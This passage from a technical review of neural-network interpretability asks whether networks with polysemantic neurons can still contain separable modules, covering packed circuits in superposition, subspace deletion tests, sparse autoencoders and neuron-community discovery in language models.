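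An ordinary rotation doesn't ignore small errors, because it turns a small input into an equally large output. The researchers therefore gave each circuit an on-indicator $\alpha$, equal to 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if not. If $r$ is one coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r+2\alpha-1)-\alpha$$

which is $r$ when $\alpha=1$ and 0 when $\alpha=0$. Two more neurons clean up the indicator in each layer by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha-\tfrac12)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha-\tfrac32)$. This returns 0 for any value below ¼ and 1 for any value above ¾.

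Always guessing the average output, zero, would give an error of 1. The table shows how many rotations the circuits completed before their error reached 1.

| Circuits active at once | Average circuit | Worst circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

With one active circuit, the formula predicts a mean squared error of only about 0.04 after the fifth rotation. Its predictions were good while errors were small. But once errors were large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let through more errors, which switched on more neurons. The researchers call this a seizure and think it starts with the indicators of inactive circuits. That explanation fits the numbers for six copies. An inactive circuit that shares neurons with one active circuit reads an indicator of about 1/6, which the clean-up step removes, but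 one that shares neurons with two can read 1/3, which is above the threshold of ¼.

One of the researchers wrote in the comments that the method works when $Td^2/D^2$ is below 0.004. For a network of this size, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which would fit even if each had its own neurons. The prospects are better for wider networks. If the same threshold holds for the network with 10,000 neurons, it could run about 4,000 circuits of width 10, four times as many as would fit without sharing but well short of the 10,000 in the example.

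Extra layers that correct errors might help. Shi and colleagues note that Adler and Shavit's networks can be chained without accumulating errors, because each one recovers its features exactly. But those features are either on or off, while a rotated vector can point in any direction, so there is no list of allowed values to round it to. Shi and colleagues think error correction could keep the circuits working for many more layers, but that fitting in many more circuits would still be very difficult.

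### Running one circuit at a time

If only one circuit is active at a time, interference can be avoided altogether. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) divides a layer of $D=1{,}024$ neurons into 128 blocks of $d=8$ and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks, which gives $D^2/d^2=128^2=16{,}384$ possible pairs. The input includes labels for the circuit's two blocks. Activity moves from the first block to the second and back, and each move computes one layer of the circuit. A large negative bias switches off all the other blocks.

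Each neuron serves 128 circuits in any given layer, but the 64 weights that connect one block to another in that layer belong to a single circuit, so changing them doesn't affect the other 16,383 circuits. Gibson tested the idea with 16,384 random circuits, using 256 extra neurons for the labels, although each circuit had only one layer. Deeper circuits need two additional layers to load the input and unload the output.

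Commenters on the post found a loophole in the task. Each circuit's input can have its own encoding, so the input could include a full description of the circuit's weights, and a single general-purpose network could then run any circuit described to it. The number of circuits would no longer indicate what the network stores. Gibson's construction does not use this loophole, since its inputs only specify which blocks to use, but the loophole makes it hard to compare designs by how many circuits they fit.

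Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, went further and shared every weight. In the simplest version, each of $K$ models has a key $c_k$, a random list of $+1$s and $-1$s. To store a model, they multiply the columns of its weight matrix by the signs in its key, then add the result to those of the other models. To run model $k$, they multiply the input by the same signs:

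$$y=W(c_k\odot x)=W_kx+\sum_{s\neq k}W_s(c_s\odot c_k\odot x)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Model $k$'s signs cancel, while the other models receive randomly flipped inputs, so their contributions mostly average out. The squared noise is proportional to $(K-1)/M$ for an input of length $M$. For 50 models and 2,048 inputs, this ratio is about 0.024.

Cheung and colleagues trained one network on 50 versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence, each with the pixels scrambled differently. An ordinary network lost its earlier skills as it learned new ones, and at the end of training its average accuracy on the last ten tasks was 61.8%. With random-sign keys, the average was 97.6%. In the widest network, with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer, accuracy on the first task was virtually unchanged after training on the other 49. The selection argument predicts that learning something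 new will damage a tangled system, but these models shared every weight and interfered very little with one another.

These models are easier to use separately than to remove. Throwing away a key makes its model inaccessible, but separating that model's weights from the sum requires both the key and a record of the changes that training made while the key was in use. Cheung and colleagues also had to tell the network which task it was doing. In a different experiment, with slowly rotating images, they gave it only rough information about the task, and it did better than an ordinary network but worse than with precise information.

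### Would training produce such a network?

These constructions are counterexamples to the first premise of the objection, at least if a module's parts have to be neurons. Their circuits are independent by design but still share neurons. Polysemantic neurons therefore cannot prove that a network has no modules. But the constructions don't make it likely that a trained network has modules.

Packing helps only if few enough circuits are active at once. The limit of $D^2/(z^2d^2)$ exceeds $D/d$ only if $z$, the number of active circuits, is below $\sqrt{D/d}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the example with 10,000 neurons, packing would stop helping at about 32 active circuits. Nobody knows how many circuits a language model uses on a typical token, but the number could easily be too high if grammar, spelling, topic and tone each involve several.

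The circuits in these constructions also run independently of one another. In a real network, a later circuit often needs the results of an earlier one, and earlier computations may determine which circuits run. The designers see no obstacle in principle to connecting circuits in series, but the scaling law may not carry over directly to circuits that interact, and the rotation test did not include interacting circuits. Some evidence suggests that language models have something like on-indicators. A comment on *Rotations in superposition* cites work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing and that control whether it looks up facts about them.

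Training can produce some parts of the packing method. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained gives each function a small group of shared neurons. In *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026), Gibson trained a small network to produce lists of tokens and found a similar code, in which each token has its own combination of neurons. Both networks have only one hidden layer, so neither has to stop errors from growing between layers. In a preliminary experiment, one of the method's designers trained other networks with a single computing layer. Their circuits settled on small groups of neurons only when the designer added noise to the inputs to imitate errors from earlier layers. This suggests that training might favor keeping circuits on small groups of neurons in deeper networks, but it is weak evidence about networks that learn from real data.

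Real models may not pack many circuits. *Rotations in superposition* reports very early results from splitting up the weights of GPT-2 Small. A layer rarely split into more pieces than it had neurons. The researchers suspect that models reuse a smaller number of general circuits. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so one circuit could handle both. If so, the limit on packing matters less, and facts that look independent may depend on the same module.

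Finding a narrow layer that handles many features cannot settle the question either. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several mechanisms could explain this, and that a layer can have a tiny average error yet fail on most inputs. Recovering the circuits from a trained model's weights would be better evidence, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) attempts this for a language model with 67 million parameters.

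## Modules as subspaces when no neuron is specialised

The packed circuits share neurons because there are too few for each circuit to have its own. Even in a layer with plenty of neurons, a module can lack neurons of its own if training spreads it over many of them. The module is then a subspace, a set of directions in the layer's activation space, and researchers have to search all directions for it instead of checking neurons one by one.

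Suppose a linear layer has four neurons and serves two tasks. Features 1 and 2 belong to task A and connect only to the first two neurons, while features 3 and 4 belong to task B and connect only to the other two. The matrix $W$ has a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. Rotating the four neurons turns it into $W'$:

$$W=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&-1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad W'=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

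$W'$ is a Hadamard matrix (a matrix of 1s and −1s with perpendicular rows) multiplied by one half. In $W$, the connections form two separate groups, and the modularity score Q is 0.5. In $W'$, every connection has the same size, and no division into groups gives a Q above 0. Setting the first neuron to zero in $W'$ damages both tasks. A linear readout that was perfect before the change then returns only three-quarters of each feature, minus a quarter of each of the other three.

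The tasks are separate, as they were in the earlier two-neuron network. Multiplying the activations by the transpose of $W'$ recovers all four features exactly. Task A occupies the plane spanned by $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$, and task B occupies the plane perpendicular to it. Deleting task A's plane removes features 1 and 2 and leaves features 3 and 4 unchanged.

The rotation hides which features belong together. In $W$, features 1 and 2 use the same neurons. In $W'$, all four features have perpendicular directions and use every neuron equally, so grouping feature 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 looks as good as grouping 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. To choose the right split, researchers need labels for the tasks or some knowledge of how the rest of the network uses the features.

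### Early tests on neurons and weights

The first studies of modularity in trained networks did not allow for rotations. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated neurons as nodes and the absolute sizes of their weights as the strengths of the edges. They divided each network into 12 groups $X_1,\dots,X_{12}$ and measured the quality of the division by its normalised cut:

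$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i}\frac{\text{connection strength from }X_i\text{ to other groups}}{\text{total connection strength of the neurons in }X_i}$$

A low value means that most connections stay within groups. They compared each network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights of every layer. The rotated layer above would fail this test because its connections are all of equal size, so shuffling them makes no difference.

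Fully connected image classifiers usually had a lower normalised cut than their shuffled copies if training included dropout, which switches off random neurons, or pruning, which removes small weights. Large classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs reliably had a lower cut than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. But a mid-sized network trained on small colour images usually did no better than its copies unless training included both dropout and pruning. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

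One of these experiments tested the selection argument fairly directly. Filan and colleagues placed two images of digits side by side. In one version, both images showed the same digit and the network had to name it. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so processing each half separately first would help. Networks trained on the sums were more clustered than those trained to name the digit when each was measured relative to its shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms.

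Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked at individual weights, because two functions can pass through the same neuron and still use different weights. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for one function. In one experiment, a recurrent network had to compute both $a+b$ and $c+d$. Removing the weights for either sum reduced accuracy on that sum from 100% to 2%, while accuracy on the other stayed at 99% or more.

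This is a clear double dissociation, but the network had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues found that networks tended to specialise their weights without reusing them, and that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were similar. From the selection argument, we would expect both sums to use the same part for addition.

Masks on individual weights can also miss modules. Suppose the matrix between two layers applies $A$ to task A's neurons and $B$ to task B's neurons. If we rotate both layers as in the example, the matrix becomes

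$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}A+B&A-B\\A-B&A+B\end{pmatrix}$$

Individual weights now combine contributions from both tasks, even though the tasks remain independent.

### Recurrent networks that learn many tasks

Neuroscientists train recurrent networks on laboratory tasks to study how one brain circuit might do many things. In 2019, a group trained 256 such networks, with different settings, on 20 tasks involving memory, comparison and categorisation. Whether the units (the networks' neurons) formed specialised clusters depended mostly on the activation function. More than 80% of the successful networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, formed only two, the fewest the clustering method could report.

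Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained similar networks on 15 tasks and found that the networks reused patterns of activity that each did one job, such as keeping a direction in memory. In softplus networks, clusters of units did these jobs. For example, removing one cluster harmed only the tasks in which the network had to wait before responding. The modules therefore matched the subtasks that several tasks shared, much as the selection argument predicts.

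Driscoll and colleagues concluded that tanh networks contain similar clusters that do not line up with individual units. They explain this by saying that computations which might interfere use perpendicular directions. If activations cannot be negative, two activity patterns are perpendicular only when no unit is active in both, because a shared active unit adds a positive amount to their dot product that no other unit can cancel. Tanh allows negative activations, so two patterns can be perpendicular while using the same units, as $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ do. A penalty on activity strengthens the tendency to use separate units, as in the networks of Dorrell and colleagues.

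Non-negative activations may not be enough, though. In the 2019 experiments, networks with a rectified tanh, which is never negative, also rarely formed more than two clusters. Driscoll and colleagues inferred hidden clusters in tanh networks from correlations between the activity in different tasks, but they did not show that removing one cluster would leave the others unharmed.

### Three ways to divide a layer

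Saha and colleagues tested this by learning a matrix $Q$ (unrelated to the modularity score) that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ in new coordinates and divides them into three blocks:

$$Qh=(z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{res}})$$

The block $z_A$ is for function A, $z_B$ is for function B, and the residual $z_{\text{res}}$ holds everything else. To delete function A's subspace, they set $z_A$ to zero and convert the result back into activations. They allowed three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last:

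- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each module has to be a group of neurons.
- An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect the space, so a module can be any subspace, but different modules have to be perpendicular.
- An invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the space, so modules need not be perpendicular.

The last of these is quite permissive. Suppose function A uses the direction $(1,0)$ with strength $a$, and function B uses $(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which is 60° away, with strength $b$. Deleting everything along $(1,0)$ removes A but also a quarter of B's readout along its own direction. An invertible matrix can recover both strengths exactly:

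$$a=h_1-\frac{h_2}{\sqrt3},\qquad b=\frac{2h_2}{\sqrt3}$$

Setting $a$ to zero and converting back leaves $b$ unchanged. The same method can separate any two directions that aren't parallel, although small errors grow as the directions get closer to parallel. To limit these errors, Saha and colleagues bounded the matrix's condition number, which is the ratio of the most it stretches any direction to the least.

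With an invertible matrix, the effect of deleting A's subspace also depends on which directions we specify for B and the residual, since the deletion has to leave those intact. A's subspace is therefore not a self-contained part in quite the same sense as when the subspaces are perpendicular and A's subspace alone determines the deletion.

The recurrent networks had labelled tasks, so Saha and colleagues trained each block to let a linear readout produce the right answers for its task. This training does not directly reward a block for excluding information about the other task. Image and language models had no such labels, so the researchers used pairs of examples that share one property and differ in another. They trained $z_A$ to place examples with the same property A close together and other examples further apart, and did the same for $z_B$ and property B.

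For the recurrent networks, they measured success with a double-dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI}=\max\bigl(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}},\Delta_B^{\text{sel}})-\max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}},\Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\;0\bigr)$$

The selective drops, $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$, are the losses of accuracy on the tasks that the deletions target. The collateral drops, $\Delta^{\text{col}}$, are the losses on the tasks that the deletions should spare. The index compares the smaller selective drop with the larger collateral drop.

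### Deleting subspaces in recurrent networks

The main test used networks with 256 units trained on 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues tried to separate a task that requires responding in the direction opposite a stimulus from one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

| Kind of module | DDI in softplus network | DDI in tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Group of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular subspace | 0.73 | 0.37 |
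| Subspace at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus network was already modular at the level of neurons. In the tanh network, deleting the units most specialised for each task impaired the other tasks so much that the index was zero, and a search for better groups of units raised it only to 0.08. Deleting subspaces instead raised it to 0.47. A random response would be correct about 20% of the time in these tasks, so the index could reach roughly 0.8 if each deletion reduced the network to guessing. The separation into subspaces was therefore substantial but incomplete.

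In a second experiment, tanh networks saw moving coloured dots and had to report either the direction of motion or the colour, depending on a cue. No group of units and no perpendicular subspaces separated the two functions, so the separation required an invertible matrix, the most flexible kind. With 15 dimensions for each function, the index averaged 0.28. The table shows how accuracy changed in one set of deletions across ten networks.

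| What was deleted | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The weaker selective drop is 31.4 percentage points and the larger collateral drop is 3.6, which gives an index of 0.278. A perfect separation would score only about 0.37, because guessing gives 50% accuracy here. The bottom row shows that both functions also depend on the residual, so they are separate from each other but not independent of the rest of the network.

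Saha and colleagues describe hidden modules as rotated off the neuron axes, which is probably too simple for tanh networks. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained networks on a similar choice between motion and colour and found different circuits. In ReLU networks, the cue suppresses the units that carry the irrelevant input. In tanh networks, the cue pushes these units to the flat end of the tanh curve, where further input barely changes their activity. A rotated copy of the ReLU solution would still work by suppression, so the tanh networks seem to have learned another way to separate the functions. This might be why a rotation was not enough to separate them.

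Tasks with shared computations did not separate. Saha and colleagues tried to separate a choice between two stimuli from a version with a delay, and from a version in which the network must ignore some stimuli. The best index for either pair was about 0.05, even with an invertible matrix. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, networks trained on five kinds of choice used overlapping subspaces for four of them and a nearly perpendicular one for the fifth, which required remembering options presented in sequence. Modules seem to follow differences in computation, so it would be a mistake to treat each task as its own module.

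### Images and sentences

For image models, the two functions were content (such as the objects in a scene and their layout) and style (such as texture and colour). Saha and colleagues combined 800 photographs with 800 painting styles to make 640,000 training images. They tested on 10,000 new images made from 100 scenes and 100 styles, so each image had 99 others with the same scene and 99 with the same style. For each image, they checked which others were nearest in each subspace.

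For language models, the two functions were syntax and meaning. In the test for meaning, a sentence had one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same grammatical structure but different content. The test for syntax reversed this, with one sentence of the same structure among 70 paraphrases.

The table gives results for Swin-Base, an image model, and Pythia-410M, a language model. The Swin-Base figures are ratios. A style ratio of 7.2 means that, among an image's nearest neighbours, the style subspace placed 7.2 times as many images of the same style as the content subspace did. A ratio of 1 means no specialisation. The Pythia figures give the relative advantage of the right subspace when retrieving a single sentence, where 0 means no advantage and 1 means the wrong subspace never finds a match.

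| Allowed matrix | Swin-Base, style | Swin-Base, content | Pythia-410M, syntax | Pythia-410M, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The study's main text attributes the language results to GPT-2 XL, but the appendix lists the same numbers under Pythia-410M and gives separate ones for GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, groups of neurons gave no advantage, while an invertible matrix gave 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for meaning.

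Most families of image models followed the same pattern, but the main exception was ResNet, a widely used family of convolutional networks. Even with an invertible matrix, the style and content ratios of the five ResNets stayed between about 1.1 and 1.3. Saha and colleagues suggest that these models encode style in a form that linear maps cannot easily separate.

The language labels are also less precise than they sound. Saha and colleagues note that paraphrases often share words with the original, which makes matching by meaning easier. They report that sentences with the same structure rarely have the same word in the same position, but all of their printed examples contain "through", "their" and "when". Because they averaged activations over all the words in a sentence, the syntax subspace may partly detect such recurring words.

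A more serious limitation is that Saha and colleagues did not delete any subspaces from the image and language models. Retrieval, like a successful probe, shows that a subspace contains information but not that the model uses it. For example, in their own motion and colour experiment, a single direction in the recurrent networks explained 77% of the variation in motion, and another did almost as well for colour, but deleting either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They propose deletion tests as the next step, such as checking whether removing the content subspace harms object recognition and spares judgments of texture.

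### Does learning the split create it?

A flexible matrix could impose a division that the network doesn't have, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the motion and colour networks, the learned matrices had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.010 for matrices learned from shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random matrices with the same amount of stretching. Shuffling the content and style labels for Swin-Base also brought its ratios back to about 1.

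They also tried to separate two properties that cannot be independent. Using handwritten digits in 100 styles, they looked for one subspace for an image's exact content and another for which digit it showed. The exact content determines the digit, so a clean separation should be impossible, and the method did not find one. It still separated content from style on the same images.

These controls make it unlikely that the method can produce a dissociation from arbitrary labels. In the recurrent networks, though, some of the improvement from one level to the next may come from the training procedure. Saha and colleagues regularly saved the version of the matrix with the best score on an approximate measure of dissociation, and they started the invertible matrices from the best orthogonal ones. The procedure can't easily explain the whole result, because the final scores came from deletions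 on new trials and the method still failed on tasks that share computations.

The controls are less informative for image and language models. Shuffled labels have no stable relation to the activations, so failing to separate them shows only that the method does not find patterns in noise. Content and style already vary independently in the images, so an invertible matrix might separate them even in a layer that merely passed both along. The controls did not include an untrained network, which would help show how much of the separation comes from training. Some of the matrices also had condition numbers of around 10,000, about what is needed in two dimensions to separate directions a hundredth of a degree apart. Most were far less extreme, and the separation did not depend on such high values.

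*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) gives better evidence that language models contain subspaces that don't depend on labels supplied by researchers. Its method uses no information about what the functions are. It rotates the activation space, divides it into blocks, and adjusts the rotation so that, within each block, each input's activations are as close as possible to those of some other input.

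This works if each block represents one variable that takes one value at a time, such as the previous word in a sentence. The activations within the block then fall along a few lines, one for each value, and every point has close neighbours. If a block combines pieces of two variables, the points spread out over all the combinations and are further from their neighbours. The method also merges blocks that remain strongly dependent on each other, so it doesn't need the number of subspaces in advance.

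Huang and Hahn tested the resulting subspaces on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had identified the circuits behind some simple tasks. They replaced the activations in one subspace with those from an input that differed in one respect, such as the previous word, and measured how much the output changed. They did this for every subspace and scored how concentrated the effect was, from 0 if all the subspaces contributed equally to nearly 1 if one accounted for all of it. The average score was 0.71 for the learned subspaces, 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for the best of the five alternatives they tried.

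The rotation was learned without the variables used in the test, so its subspaces can't have been fitted to them. The test also intervenes on the model instead of just reading its activations. But it shows only that a piece of information is concentrated in one subspace. That subspace may also carry information that other functions need, so the result is not a double dissociation.

### How many subspaces fit

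Separate subspaces must divide a layer's dimensions between them. If each function in the motion and colour networks needs about 15 dimensions, at most 17 such functions fit into 256 units. In Swin-Base, content and style separated well only when neither used more than about 40% of the dimensions. A layer therefore has room for a few broad functions, but a language model may contain thousands of narrower mechanisms.

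Allowing subspaces at any angle doesn't remove the limit. Suppose each mechanism uses one direction, and there are more mechanisms than dimensions. At least one direction is then a combination of the others:

$$v_1=c_2v_2+c_3v_3+\dots+c_nv_n$$

A linear deletion that leaves $v_2,\dots,v_n$ unchanged also leaves any linear combination of them unchanged, including $v_1$, so it cannot remove mechanism 1. The circuits in the network from *Rotations in superposition* would need 2,228 dimensions per layer to have separate subspaces, but each layer has only 1,000.

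Saha and colleagues ask whether one function can fail without the other, which they distinguish from the question of superposition. Their results undermine the inference that a network with mixed neurons has no modules, but they don't show that modules remain separable when the mechanisms outnumber the dimensions.

Superposition and separate subspaces can coexist. Huang and Hahn trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with 40 features and 12 dimensions. The features formed two independent groups of 20, and at most one feature from each group was present at a time. In the trained network, each group had its own five-dimensional subspace, perpendicular to the other, with the group's 20 features packed inside it. Their method found the two subspaces from the activations alone.

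Deleting one of these subspaces removes a whole group of features and spares the other group, so the network is modular at the level of subspaces even though it has more than three times as many features as dimensions. This modularity depends on which features occur together, as in the original toy model. Features within a group are not separated in this way, so with 20 features in five dimensions, linearly deleting one will generally damage others in the same group.

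## Modules among learned features

A layer can hold more groups of features than separate subspaces, but the groups then overlap. To look for modules among such groups, researchers first need a list of the network's features, which they usually get by training a sparse autoencoder on the activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two layers. The encoder turns a vector of activations $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, one for each latent, and the decoder uses that list to rebuild $x$. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this form:

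$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\bigr),\qquad \hat x=b_d+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1 in activation space, $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ on this input, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

averaged over many inputs. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second charges for every active latent, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few. The set of directions is the autoencoder's dictionary.

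The example of three colours in two dimensions shows why the dictionary needs more latents than the layer has dimensions. Two latents have only two directions, which is too few to give each colour its own. With three latents, each reading along one colour's direction, the ReLU removes the interference when only one colour is present, so the reconstruction is exact.

This also avoids the limit on deleting subspaces. Deleting red's direction from the layer damages green, but subtracting $f_{\text{red}}d_{\text{red}}$ leaves a purely green input unchanged, because $f_{\text{red}}$ is zero there. The encoder determines which features are present in each input. It makes mistakes when red and green occur together, since each of their latents then has a strength of only ½. As in the toy model, the method relies on features being sparse.

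Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to the middle of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

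Whether latents are the network's own units doesn't determine whether they form modules. Real features could be too entangled to form any modules, and a group of latents could be a good module even if the autoencoder split the group into individual latents arbitrarily.

### Are latents the network's own units?

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. The sparsity penalty alone can cause this. Suppose a network represents a poodle as $c+s_1$ and a beagle as $c+s_2$, where $c$ is a shared "dog" direction and all three directions are perpendicular unit vectors. A dictionary with a latent for each of $c$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ would match the network, but two latents would be active on every dog, giving a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary with latents along $(c+s_1)/\sqrt2$ and $(c+s_2)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs both breeds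 just as well, with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favors the dictionary that leaves out the network's "dog" feature. If some texts mention dogs without naming a breed, the dictionary may keep a "dog" latent that turns off whenever a breed has its own latent, a problem called absorption.

A network can also arrange related values along a curve or surface in activation space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that sparse autoencoders cover such a shape with many local, partly redundant latents, and it recommends analysing groups of latents as units.

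Dictionaries also vary between training runs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really made of features, but they found similar features in different models, which suggests that some features are more than a by-product of one training run.

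A test by Korznikov and colleagues may explain how both findings can be true. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 latents each. When all the features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions, and one of these three matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, which fixes the number of latents that can be active on each input, matched 99.9%, so the activations did contain the information needed to find them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, the fourth kind matched 43% and the others 7–9%, and nearly all the matches were among the most common features. If autoencoders trained on real activations behave the same way, only the common features would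 recur from run to run.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual measures of quality would detect a bad dictionary. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, but kept the cosine similarity between every direction and its random starting value at 0.8 or higher. These restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones. When another model used written descriptions of the latents to predict when they would be active, it was right 87% of the time for the restricted autoencoders and 90% for the ordinary ones. On a test of changing one fact about a subject without changing others, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

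The restriction is loose, because a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can still turn towards it until their cosine similarity is 0.6. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the random directions completely, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Learned directions therefore do capture something about the network. But a latent with a clear description and a good test score may still not be one of the network's own units. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of autoencoders in general.

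### Latents that are active together

Splitting matters less if all the pieces of a feature end up in the same module. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for large groups among 16,000 latents from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which latents were active in the same block. For each pair of latents, they computed the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

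$$\phi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\bullet}\,n_{0\bullet}\,n_{\bullet1}\,n_{\bullet0}}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of blocks in which both latents were active, $n_{00}$ the number in which neither was, and $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ the numbers in which only the first or only the second was. The terms under the root are the numbers of blocks in which each latent was active or inactive. Li and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to divide the latents into groups, which they call lobes. With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

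Li and colleagues then tested whether latents in the same lobe also point in similar directions. They clustered the latents by direction, and these clusters matched the lobes 954 standard deviations better than when they shuffled the labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction, and it did 74 standard deviations better than one trained on random directions.

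These results rule out chance, but they don't show the match is close. With 16,000 latents split into two equal groups, two divisions that agree on 64% of the latents would be about 950 standard deviations above chance, even though guessing would give 50% agreement.

The lobes also look more like topics than mechanisms. A latent for brackets and a latent for variable names will both be active in the same block of code even if neither affects the other. Li and colleagues did not delete a lobe to see which abilities the model would lose.

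Their result on directions still bears on the objection to modularity. In the toy model, features that occurred together took perpendicular directions when there was room, so most of the overlap was between unrelated groups. In Gemma, latents with similar directions tended to be active together. If the same is true of the underlying features, more of the interference stays within a lobe, and unrelated jobs disturb each other less than the toy model suggests. But feature splitting could produce the same pattern, because several latents that cover one feature would have similar directions and be active in the same documents.

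To identify mechanisms as well as topics, researchers need to know how latents affect one another. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) selects the latents for one subject area and builds two graphs from them. One links latents that occur together, and the other shows how latents influence those in later layers.

A recent search for modules in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, did include deletion tests, but its units were neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, took 10 million prompts and estimated how much each neuron influenced the predicted next token. Their estimate was

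$$a_j=\left|h_j\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation and $p(\hat y)$ is the probability of the model's preferred token. They kept the top five neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together far more often than their individual frequencies would predict. An algorithm then divided this graph into communities of at most 128 neurons.

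The researchers tested each community on new prompts, using some or all of the layers it spans. Deleting the community had to change the model's prediction substantially, and deleting nearly all the neurons in those layers had to do the same. Deleting everything in those layers except the community and a few widely used neurons, which rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, had to leave the prediction almost unchanged. One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Those six layers have 86,016 neurons, but keeping only the community and four of the widely used neurons usually preserved the prediction.

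On 10.3% of new prompts, some community passed all the tests in at least one layer, compared with 3% for shuffled communities. Only 3.3% of prompts had a community that passed in 12 or more layers. Small groups of neurons can therefore do recognisable jobs in an ordinary language model, despite superposition. But these tests only cover prompts where the community matters. A double dissociation would also require that deleting the community does little damage elsewhere. The algorithm puts each neuron in only one community each time it divides the graph, so it is poorly suited to finding modules that share neurons, as the packed circuits do.

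### Circuits made of latents

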